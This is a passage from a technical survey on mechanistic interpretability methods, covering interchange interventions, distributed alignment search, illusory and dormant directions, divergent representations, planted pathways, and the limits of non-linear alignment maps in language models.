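In their reply, for example, Wu and colleagues found an accuracy of 0 percent for every single head in layer 8, including heads 6 and 10, which earlier work had identified as carriers of the signal. Those two heads together scored below 20 percent, yet leaving either out of the full set caused the largest drops in accuracy. A score near zero can therefore mean that a component carries nothing, or too little to change the answer by itself. The effect of the whole MLP is better evidence that it plays no useful role. The two groups agree on that narrower point, since Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP activations carry hardly any information about the name's position.

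### The same test on both directions

Wu and colleagues applied the null-space test only to the good direction in the toy network. The row-space part of the illusory direction is √2 × (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part keeps 40 percent of the original effect. The illusory direction therefore does better on this test than the good one.

These figures depend on whether the row-space part of a direction, which is shorter than the direction itself, is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues leave its length unchanged, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the line it spans, which amounts to rescaling it. The length affects the patch twice, once when measuring the difference between the states and once when adding it back, so rescaling divides the effect by the squared length. The squared length is 0.2 for the good direction and 0.4 for the illusory one.

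| Direction in the toy network | Whole direction | Row-space part at its own length | Row-space part rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: (0, 0, 1) | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Illusory: (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 100% | 40% | 100% |

According to a footnote in the reply, the original code rescales both parts, which would make the good direction look even more illusory. But rescaling removes the gap. The objection to the toy example doesn't hold for the test as Makelov and colleagues ran it, but their version can't detect the illusion in the toy network either.

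Both directions score 100 percent because the toy network has only one output. Its row space is a single line, along (0, 2, 1), so every direction that affects the output has the same row-space part after rescaling. That line also carries the real signal, so it can't be dormant. In GPT-2's MLP, the row space has 768 dimensions, and a direction's row-space part can point where activations hardly vary.

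In GPT-2, the MLP direction fails and the residual direction passes under either convention. If later layers respond roughly linearly, the row-space part of the MLP direction, kept at its own length of 0.75, would have an effect of about 8 percent instead of 13.5 percent. The row-space part of the residual direction, kept at its own length of 0.91, would still have an effect of about 106 percent.

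### Which description is the right one

Makelov and colleagues had themselves observed that the toy example depends on its axes. In an appendix, they rotate the hidden layer so that its axes lie along (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, −2) and (−1, 1, 1). The first new coordinate varies with x and affects the output, so the formerly illusory direction now carries the signal. The second is disconnected, since it varies with x but has an output weight of zero. The third is dormant, since it is always zero but has a non-zero output weight. The old unit 3 is a combination of the second and third directions, so anyone who started from the rotated network would call it the illusion.

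They break this symmetry by relying on the division of a transformer into components. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. They expect descriptions that respect this boundary to be simpler, because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. If units 1 and 2 of the toy network stand for an MLP and unit 3 for the residual stream, exchanging units 1 and 2 together leaves the output at 1, while exchanging unit 3 changes it to 5. Patching a component's whole state therefore distinguishes the two directions, which the null-space test could not do. It also distinguishes them in GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP scores −8 percent. But this works only if one already accepts the components as the right units.

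Even then, the MLP might contain two active signals that cancel, like the x and −x in the reply's formula. Exchanging the whole MLP would exchange both signals and show no effect. Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly, or that every MLP on the path would be involved when most circuits use few components. The counterweights found by Ahmad and colleagues show that partial cancellation is common, so this argument shouldn't count for much on its own. The random MLP is more persuasive because it yields the same kind of direction without any training. Finding such a direction in a trained MLP is therefore no evidence that training put a pair of cancelling signals there.

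### Harmless and harmful departures

A dormant direction hardly varies on ordinary inputs, so a patch that moves the state along it produces an activation the network would not normally have. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such activations in general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* and call them divergent representations. Even a patch that involves no training can produce them. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin of a plane. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes always contain the points made by combining coordinates in this way.

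Grant and colleagues compared ordinary and altered activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and exchanging subspaces with Boundless DAS. All three produced activations that differed measurably from ordinary ones. That alone doesn't invalidate a result, because the difference may not affect the computation.

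A patch's departure from the model's usual activations is harmless to many claims if it lies in what is called the behavioural null space, the set of changes that leave the output of all later layers the same. This extends the idea of a single matrix's null space to the rest of the network. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, a patch can give that coordinate an unusual size without changing their output.

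Harmful departures activate hidden pathways, parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary inputs of the relevant kind but influence the output after the patch. In one example, a small network assigns inputs to class A if any of its three units is active. Ordinary members of class A activate the first or the second unit, and no ordinary input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to two members of class B moves both into class A, as intended. But one of them is assigned to class A only because it activates the third unit, so its new label is no evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A.

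A patch can also do damage that appears only in another context. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third class, C, to the same network. Ordinary activations never lead to class C while the context value is below 1, but the patched activation does from 0.75 upwards. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would find nothing wrong. Such a patch can be acceptable for controlling the output in known contexts, but not for studying the network's own mechanism.

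To tell the two kinds of departure apart, they propose the following test:

1. Find the ordinary activations of the intended class that are closest to the patched one.
2. Find the main directions in which these neighbours vary, and project the patched activation onto them.
3. Take what the projection removed as the departure.
4. Add this departure to many ordinary activations, and call it harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance.

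The test is approximate and can miss effects in contexts outside its sample. Grant and colleagues propose a remedy that is applied during the search instead. For each patched state, it averages ordinary states in which the variables of the high-level causal model have the values that the patch should produce. A penalty called the counterfactual latent loss then pushes the patched state towards this average. On the Alpaca price task, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to ordinary ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In small artificial networks, alignments trained with a version of the penalty also worked better on classes held out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from ordinary activations, and they warn that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

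### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested these ideas by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters, so that they knew the answer in advance. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, but a patch can activate them. Switching the pathways off shows which successful patches depended on them.

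The distance between a patched state and ordinary ones was a poor indicator of whether a patch had succeeded through a planted pathway. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", two distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying such successes, where 0.5 is chance. The patched states in these cases were closer to ordinary ones than those in genuine successes, perhaps because a small change is enough to activate a pathway. The test proposed by Grant and colleagues was inconsistent, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87 across models, tasks and types of pathway. These results are also a reason to doubt a remedy that only keeps the patched state close to ordinary ones.

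Liu and Chen had more success by examining MLP neurons further downstream. Their method restricts these neurons to the range of values they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

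The experiments also show how readily DAS finds such routes. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on planted pathways of the kinds that drive neurons out of range. On a verb agreement task, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task in GPT-2 from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The experiments did not test this penalty on the larger models.

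Planted pathways show what DAS does when an easy shortcut exists, but not how often networks contain one. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches of the usual kinds relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen then prevented DAS from using the direction it normally finds and the main direction of variation at the site. In Pythia-6.9B, it still found 2,232 successful patches, none of which relied heavily on such neurons. They consider this consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that a real signal can extend beyond a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successful patches on verb agreement under the same restriction did rely on them. Those neurons are ordinarily active, so the patches don't appear to activate dormant units, and Liu and Chen treat them only as possible cases of a wrong mechanism.

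The low rates apply to patches of the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had already expected fewer illusions, not to patches of MLP neurons, where they found the illusions they reported. In the models with planted pathways, the check detected 80 to 94 percent of the patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism and drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent of those that used only unusual combinations of ordinary values.

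## When a learned subspace has a larger effect than the whole state

Exchanging activations along either of the directions that Makelov and colleagues learned in GPT-2 changed the model's answer more than exchanging the complete activations. This is not unusual. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. Its scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching, which copies the entire state at a site. If such scores measure how strongly a network uses a representation, a single direction contributes more than the whole state that contains it.

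Tanyel and Ayvaz asked whether this excess comes from the network or from the way DAS chooses the direction. They used whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no learning and only transfers what the network computed at the site. In their running example, Qwen2.5-0.5B is given "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is" and should continue with "great". The source input replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with "vile" and "hated", so the correct continuation is "terrible". They patched the readout, which is the last token's state after the final layer. The model computes its logits from this state alone, so whole-state patching there has exactly the total effect T. Patching only the direction that DAS learned had an effect of 2.98 T.

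### Why a part can exceed the whole

At a given site, let w be the gradient of the logit difference z, which gives the rise in z per unit of movement along each axis. Moving the state by a small vector v changes z by about w · v. This is a first-order approximation, which ignores the way w itself changes as the state moves. A patch along a direction d of length 1 moves the state by (d · Δ) d, where Δ is again the difference between the source and base states, so its effect is about

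e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

To average over many pairs of inputs, Tanyel and Ayvaz collect the products of w and Δ in a symmetric matrix, where E stands for the average over pairs:

M = ½ E[wΔᵀ + Δwᵀ]

The average effect of a direction d is then dᵀMd. The average effect of the whole state is E[w · Δ], which equals tr M, the sum of M's diagonal entries.

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to tr M, the effect of the whole state. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions have a negative combined effect. The effect of a single direction ranges from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of M, and it is largest along the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Researchers can compute this range before training anything.

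Suppose the state changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Then M has rows (1, ½) and (½, 0), trace 1, and eigenvalues 1.207 and −0.207.

| What the patch exchanges | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of Δ | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Direction of w | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Best direction, halfway between Δ and w | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Direction perpendicular to the best one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

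Patching the best direction moves the state slightly less far than patching the whole state does, but some of that movement is along the second axis, where the input itself causes no movement. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it undoes this movement along the second axis. A subspace can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state even if nothing in the network counteracts the answer.

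If the gradient is instead w = (0, 1), whole-state patching moves the state along an axis that doesn't affect the output, so its effect is 0. Patching along the best direction, (1, 1)/√2, moves the state by (½, ½) and has an effect of 0.5. This case combines a disconnected and a dormant direction, as in the previous section, and is the extreme case of a more general geometry.

When all pairs share one gradient direction, the largest possible effect depends only on the angle θ between that direction and the average change of the state:

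λ₁ / tr M = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions are usually close to perpendicular, so it should be easy to find a subspace with a much larger effect than the whole state. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout.

### How the training loss sets the effect

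The usual loss for DAS favors the direction with the largest effect. This loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the patched model gives to the source input's answer. Suppose that answer is "terrible" and the unpatched model gives it a probability of 0.7 on the source input. A patch that raises the probability to 0.95 has a lower loss than one that reproduces the 0.7, so training keeps pushing the probability above what the source input produces.

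The squared error (e − T)² is lowest when the effect e equals the target T, and it rises if the patch overshoots. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* proposes matching the full set of next-token probabilities from the source run instead. The paper's motivation is that strong training objectives make steering methods prone to overfitting.

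Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these losses on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks cover grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and other entities, and the sentences about Mary and John. Training with each loss started from the same three random directions, so differences between the results come from the loss. The table covers the 1168 combinations of model and task with enough test pairs and a clearly positive T.

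| Loss | Effect of the learned direction at the readout |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Above T in 1103 of 1168 cases, with medians of 1.64 to 3.00 T per model |
| Squared error aimed at T | A median of 3.0% away from T |
| Match to the source run's probabilities | Medians of 0.91 to 1.06 T per model |

The first-order theory also predicts how large an effect training with cross-entropy can produce. On the tasks with two answers, the angle alone predicted the largest effect of any single direction with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6 percent, depending on the model. This range excludes Gemma-2-9B, which the approximation fits less well because the model compresses its final logits. The directions that DAS learned were close to the top eigenvector of M, with a median cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.98 per model.

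Cross-entropy falls short of the maximum, and the reason supports the same explanation. In some grammatical tasks, the base input's answer is "ever", to which the models already give a very low probability. Lowering it further would raise z a lot but hardly change the probability of the source answer, so it would barely lower the cross-entropy. These tasks account for 27 of the 28 cases in which some direction exceeded T but DAS did not.

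Exchanging more dimensions doesn't remove the excess. With two answers, the theoretical maximum is the same for any number of dimensions short of the whole space, and experiments with up to 64 dimensions closely matched this prediction. With many answers, extra dimensions can create an excess. When the sentences about Mary and John used twenty different names, no single direction exceeded T in any model, because each pair of names has its own gradient, but DAS with 16 dimensions exceeded T in every model.

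Testing on new examples, the usual protection against overfitting, removes only effects specific to the training examples. A direction that pushes every answer too far will also do so on new examples. On held-out prompts about facts, DAS still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could do so. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, but the learned directions also had much smaller effects on those sentences, with a median of 0.45 T on one set of grammatical tests.

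In larger models, a single direction could exceed the whole state's effect by a wider margin. In the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the largest effect of a single direction, measured in multiples of T, grew by a median of 24 to 41 percent from the smallest to the largest of three sizes, and the effect of DAS grew by 16 to 29 percent.

### Inside the network

A single site before the readout usually carries only part of what the output depends on, so researchers have to measure the effect, G, of patching the whole state there. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided each sentence into regions, such as the subject or the verb, and called one region at one layer a cell. They patched a cell by copying the state at the region's last token. They mapped 78 tasks at every second layer in six models of up to a billion parameters.

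They also wanted a reference that would be harder to exceed, so they used G*. This is the larger of the effect of patching the cell alone and the effect the cell adds when they also patch one other region of the same layer.

In the movie review, copying the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 moves the answer by 0.09 T, while copying only the DAS direction there moves it by 0.86 T. Across all six models, DAS significantly exceeded G at 16,489 of the 18,221 cells that the change of input reaches, by a median of 0.14 T. It did so at 94 to 97 percent of these cells on the grammatical tasks and 53 to 81 percent on the others. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on the three tasks for which they were mapped.

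DAS had a clear positive effect and G* did not at 4300 cells, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call off-route. Most of the effects there were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. But a researcher who marks every cell where DAS works would include these cells and conclude that the network spreads the variable over more places than it does. Makelov and colleagues warned that this could happen when researchers search one MLP after another. It evidently also happens in the residual stream, where they had expected fewer illusions.

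The choice of loss also affects the size of the learned effects. With a squared error whose target was T, they were a median of 0.09 T above G, almost as far as with cross-entropy, because most cells produce only a fraction of T. This loss also left 4354 cells off-route. When the squared error's target was each cell's own G instead, the learned effects were close to G.

Untrained directions, and not only those learned by DAS, can have a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz took two untrained directions, the average difference between the classes and the average gradient. Summed over the cells, these had 0.88 and 0.93 times the effect of whole-state patching. The direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect of whole-state patching, as the geometry predicts.

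The first-order theory describes these cells less well than it describes the readout. It predicts only moderately well which cells have a large excess. At 4894 cells, at least one run of DAS exceeded λ₁, and most of the effect there passed through changes in attention.

### The role of attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. A token with a weight of 1 percent contributes almost nothing to what the head copies. Raising its score by about 4.6, with the other scores unchanged, brings the weight to 50 percent, and the head then copies mostly from that token.

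The geometry of the previous example also applies to these scores. If a is the gradient of the score with respect to the state at the token, whole-state patching changes the score by about a · Δ, while patching along the best direction changes it by ½(a · Δ + |a||Δ|). When the head is insensitive to the difference between the inputs, a · Δ is zero and whole-state patching doesn't change the attention. Patching along a learned direction can still raise the score and make the head attend to a token it would normally ignore.

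To measure how much this contributes, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches while holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run. This removed 58 percent of DAS's total excess over G and 75 percent of its effect at the off-route cells. Freezing attention removed only 10 percent of the effect of whole-state patching, so it doesn't simply disable the model. Freezing has no effect on patches at the readout, because no attention follows.

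At the verb in the movie review, nearly all of the excess depends on attention. One run of DAS gives another reason to doubt the direction it found. Patching along this direction makes the last token attend more to the verb when the source review is negative, but when the source review is positive, it lowers that attention and moves the answer by only 0.03 T. If the model stored the verb's sentiment along this direction and used it there, we would expect the patch to work with either kind of source review.

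The formula for the scores explains how such a rise is possible but predicts poorly where the rise happens. It covers only the first block that reads the patched site, and the largest rise often came in a later block. It was also no better than simple quantities, such as the size of the change in the state, at identifying the cells where attention mattered. The kind of task made a clear difference. Freezing attention removed 57 to 72 percent of DAS's effect on two groups of long-distance grammatical tasks, but only 16 to 26 percent on subject-verb agreement.

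These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and Chen, who found that hardly any successful patches in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal range. But their check restricts only MLP neurons at the last token and leaves attention unrestricted, so it could miss a patch that makes an attention head copy ordinary information from an unusual place. They also counted only patches that reversed the answer, and most off-route effects are too small to do that.

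### CausalGym's ranking reconsidered

CausalGym tests whether patching a model's activations along a direction can change its grammatical predictions. In one task, the prompt is "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", and the model should give "any" a higher probability than "some". Replacing "No" with "The" should reverse this. The score of a patch is the change in the log odds of the two answers, which equals the change in z. For each method, the benchmark takes the highest score of any region at each layer and averages over layers.

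Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS could force almost any output, so they also ran control tasks in which the correct answers were arbitrary words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". They defined selectivity as the real score minus the control score. The table shows both for Pythia-1b, averaged over the 29 tasks.

| Method | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
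| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of class means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole-state patching | 4.23 | 4.29 |

DAS has by far the highest score, but the probe is more selective. CausalGym attributes much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training. Selectivity adjusts for this only over a whole task, so it doesn't show at which sites the network itself produces the effect.

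Tanyel and Ayvaz compared every published score with whole-state patching and found that DAS scored higher in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods scored higher in 112 of 1740 comparisons. They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source inputs, an error that affects 19 of the 29 tasks. In the five smaller models they reran, correcting it raised the score for the difference of class means on those tasks from 58–78 percent of the whole-state patching score to 96–98 percent, and the probes came equally close. Part of the published gap between DAS and these simpler methods therefore came from the error, but DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching after the correction.

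DAS's higher scores might still be justified if it had found better places to intervene. To check this, Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps in six models and measured G* at the region where DAS scored highest in each layer. DAS exceeded G* there by 1.02 to 1.08 times the entire gap between DAS and whole-state patching, so the network itself produced about as large an effect at the regions DAS selected as at the best regions for whole-state patching.

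The comparison confirms some of what CausalGym reported about location. In the task with "any", Arora and colleagues inferred that Pythia-1b moves the negation from the start of the sentence to "that", then to "has", and then to the main verb. The largest effect of whole-state patching follows the same path. It is at the first word through layer 3, at "that" in layer 4, at "has" up to layer 8, and at the main verb from layer 9. But DAS still has an effect at the first word after the negation has moved. In layers 6 to 8, that effect is 1.1 to 1.4 T, compared with at most 0.06 T for whole-state patching, and freezing attention removes at least 97 percent of it.

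Arora and colleagues also applied DAS to earlier stages of the model's training. After 1000 steps, the negation seemed to pass directly to the end of the sentence. The stop at "has" appeared by step 2000 and the one at "that" by step 3000. If the stops in the maps are real, training spread the information over more positions, although the task stayed the same.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can miss an excess, because accuracy cannot rise further once whole-state patching produces the right answer on every pair. Accuracy can reveal an excess when whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong. Of the 16,489 cells with an excess, DAS was also significantly more accurate than whole-state patching at 8,800.

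Patching a subspace should be more accurate than patching the whole state when the task is to change one variable and leave the others alone. In the multiple-choice task of Mueller and colleagues, whole-state patching copies both the position and the letter of the correct option, so a subspace that carries only the position should do better. The comparison is most informative when the desired output is the source input's own answer, as in CausalGym.

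Curt Tigges and colleagues reported that a learned sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b restored 109.8 percent of the logit difference at a site where patching the whole state restores exactly 100 percent. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, they got 114.7 percent, with an interval from 85.0 to 137.4. That interval includes 100 percent, so the direction may not have a larger effect than the whole state.

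### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect e of a learned direction should also do the following:

1. Measure G*, with an interval that reflects the variation between test pairs. At the readout, or when patching every position of a layer, this is simply T.
2. Report e/G*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
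3. If G* is not clearly above zero but e is, do not conclude that the network uses the site. If e is also clearly larger than G*, the site is off-route.

They recommend repeating the patch with frozen attention in every case. For the verb "cherished" at layer 10, e is 0.86 T and G* is 0.102 T (interval 0.093 to 0.110), a ratio of 8.5 (interval 7.8 to 9.3). Freezing attention lowers e to 0.09 T, a reduction of 89 percent. The site therefore carries some sentiment that the network uses, but only about an eighth of what DAS alone would suggest.

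The check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients, and it works for directions found by any method. A low ratio isn't evidence against a method, because patching a direction alone can have a smaller effect than the cell has in combination with another region.

### What the comparison can miss

The reference can fail when a site carries two features with opposing effects. Suppose both features change between the inputs, so Δ = (1, 1), but the first raises z and the second lowers it, so w = (1, −1). Whole-state patching changes z by 1 − 1 = 0, while exchanging the first feature alone changes it by 1. A researcher who followed the third step would find no evidence that the network uses the site, although it uses both features.

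Apart from the choice of axes and a factor of two, this is the same as the earlier example with a dormant direction, so a single pair of inputs isn't enough to distinguish them. Using inputs that change only one of the features is enough, because the state then moves along that feature's direction, and it would never move along a dormant one.

Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a test of this kind on CausalGym's agreement tasks, where the two subjects differ in noun as well as number, such as "senators" and "minister". The change of noun might have counteracted the change in number and made whole-state patching look weak. On new pairs that differed only in number, DAS's median effect at the readout still ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 T across models, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T on the original pairs. This rules out the noun as the explanation, but not some other feature that always accompanies the plural.

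Cancellation is also an unlikely explanation for the off-route cells. The upper end of the interval for G* was below 0.013 T at nine in ten of them, so opposing features would have to cancel almost perfectly at thousands of cells. Partial cancellation is more plausible at other cells, given the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found, and some of the excess there could come from isolating a feature that the network uses.

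G* also leaves out some combinations of sites, because it copies only the last token of a region and adds at most one other region of the same layer. If the network depends on three regions together, or carries the information in an earlier token of a region, G* can be near zero at a site that matters. Where G* included a second region, it exceeded G by a median of only 0.002 T, so pairs of regions seldom made much difference. This makes it less likely that larger combinations matter, but doesn't rule it out.

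The experiments cover interchange interventions in models without instruction tuning. Tanyel and Ayvaz say it is an open question whether a direction trained to suppress a behaviour would act on the route the network normally uses or leave that route in place.

Even with a perfect reference, the check measures only the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct. In the first example, the directions of Δ and w both have an effect of exactly 1, although they are 45 degrees apart. A loss aimed at G guarantees an effect of plausible size, but many directions have an effect of that size. The illusory direction in the previous section's toy network would also pass the check, because its effect exactly equals that of the whole state.

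A good direction can also have a larger effect than the whole state, as the one in GPT-2's residual stream did. Makelov and colleagues supported that direction by connecting it to the heads that write and read the position signal, a connection that the size of an effect can't establish.

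## Flexible alignment maps and random-network controls

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses a rotation as its alignment map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear maps, which could find variables that no rotation can isolate. However, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted map can align almost any network with any algorithm for the same task. They then trained flexible maps that aligned random-weight networks with such algorithms.

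### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The theorem has five conditions:

- The inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs have different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
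- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some invertible alignment map achieves an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 percent. Even a transformer with random weights can meet the second condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that such a transformer keeps all inputs distinct with probability 1, if one ignores rounding.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. For example, a network that computes the conjunction of x₁ and x₂ has four possible inputs, so each layer has four ordinary states. The map relabels the states for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. It assigns the first coordinate to a variable V of the algorithm and leaves the second unused.

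An interchange intervention with the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1) copies the first coordinate and gives (4, 2). No ordinary input produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any state not already assigned to another pair. The pair also identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's output after the intervention. If V is the value of x₁, that output is "true", and the map translates (4, 2) into a state from which the network outputs "true".

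Another algorithm for conjunction could store in V whether the two inputs are equal, then output "true" if V and x₁ are both true. After the same exchange, it outputs "false", so its map translates (4, 2) into a state that leads to "false". The map for either algorithm needs only 12 such entries, one for each ordered pair of different inputs. The map contains the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and have a state that leads to each answer.

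### Alignment with random networks

To see whether gradient descent can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared exchanges of individual neurons, rotations, and RevNets, which are exactly invertible neural networks. The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With rotations, IIA for the equality relations dropped substantially in the last of the network's three layers. With a RevNet, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible map scored over 80 percent even on a network with random weights, compared with about 50 percent for chance.

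The second task used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's one variable records whether the first or the second name is repeated. RevNets aligned the algorithm nearly perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. They also aligned it, somewhat less accurately, with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which can't do the task.

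Models that fail the task violate the theorem's last condition. They can still reach high IIA because it measures only the output after an exchange, and the map determines nearly every state that an exchange produces.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a search may not find it. On the equality task, no map scored much above 50 percent for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. The information was available, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs shared a state. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 percent on them, but with 1.28 million it stayed at or below 55 percent even on its training data. So although a flexible map of limited size can fit far too many algorithms, it can't fit all of them.

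### The case for linear maps

Researchers who use a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but if they leave the map unrestricted, they can find variables that the network doesn't compute. For example, with a flexible enough map, a developer might find the variable "the rater will like this answer" in a network with random weights, which has no learned objective.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this problem to the older philosophical question of what makes a physical system run a particular program. An early answer was that there must be a mapping from the system's states to the program's states under which their transitions match. Critics objected that under a suitable mapping almost anything, even a rock, runs almost any program. This objection convinced many philosophers that the mapping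 needs stricter conditions. Geiger et al. warn that loose conditions may also justify too many claims about what a system represents, and recommend studying the question through generalization and prediction.

One possible restriction is to require the alignment map to be linear. A reason to do so, besides convenience, is that attention heads and MLP blocks begin by multiplying the state, after some rescaling, by a matrix, so they can access a variable in a linear subspace in one step. An eight-layer RevNet used as the alignment map can perform eight layers of computation that the network itself may never perform.

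The restriction also fits the results on Pythia-410m. The linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100 percent only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formalize the intuition. They also note that the map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's task performance, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

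The hypothesis that networks encode variables linearly can be false for a particular variable. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks store sequences in strongly non-linear forms and that language models encode some syntax non-linearly.

### Paying for flexibility

Researchers who allow non-linear maps need a way to penalize their flexibility. The same problem arises with probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorize its training data, and researchers who study probes never agreed on a solution.

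The most convincing check so far is to test the map on inputs that share as little as possible with its training data. In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, even complex maps failed on the random version of Pythia-410m, apparently because they had memorized how that network encodes particular names. On the trained version, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one scored reasonably well.

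Testing on new names guards against memorization, but the map could still do some of the computation itself. If a trained network stores all the names in a consistent format but never compares them, a flexible map could learn to compare them, and the comparison would work for new names too.

Another option is to limit the map's capacity directly, though this is not enough by itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations through linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. Such maps can't amplify a weak signal, so a variable counts only if its signal is strong. The rotations in DAS already satisfy this limit because they preserve lengths, yet DAS can produce effects larger than those of the whole state.

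Researchers can also plot IIA against the capacity of the alignment map instead of reporting a single score. For Pythia-410m, an eight-layer RevNet reached nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, so its score can't show what the model learned. RevNets with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, while the model began to learn the task at around step 3000. That smaller maps became sufficient as training progressed is better evidence that training made the variable more accessible.

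Such curves don't determine where to set the limit, and they depend on the kind of map. A format that takes a RevNet many layers to decode might be simple for another type of function to decode. The search can also fail for practical reasons. In one of five versions of Pythia-410m trained from different random starting points, Sutter and colleagues found no alignment even with a RevNet, although the model had learned the task. They suspect they hadn't trained the map well enough.

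### Which maps preserve location

A non-linear map can preserve information about where a concept is. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider representations in which each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that a change of coordinates is guaranteed to keep every possible set of concepts in separate blocks only if it recodes each block separately and then, at most, reorders the coordinates. The recoding within a block can be arbitrarily non-linear as long as it is invertible. Such recoding gives a search for an alignment map no advantage, because exchanging a whole block copies the same content whichever coordinates describe it.

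Mixing the blocks, by contrast, can leave concepts without separate locations. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and carry one concept each. We can replace them with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and y₂, which equals x₂. This loses no information, and all predictions about interventions still hold if we translate the interventions too. But recovering x₁ now requires both y₁ and y₂, and setting x₁ to 0 means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than fixing a coordinate at a constant value.

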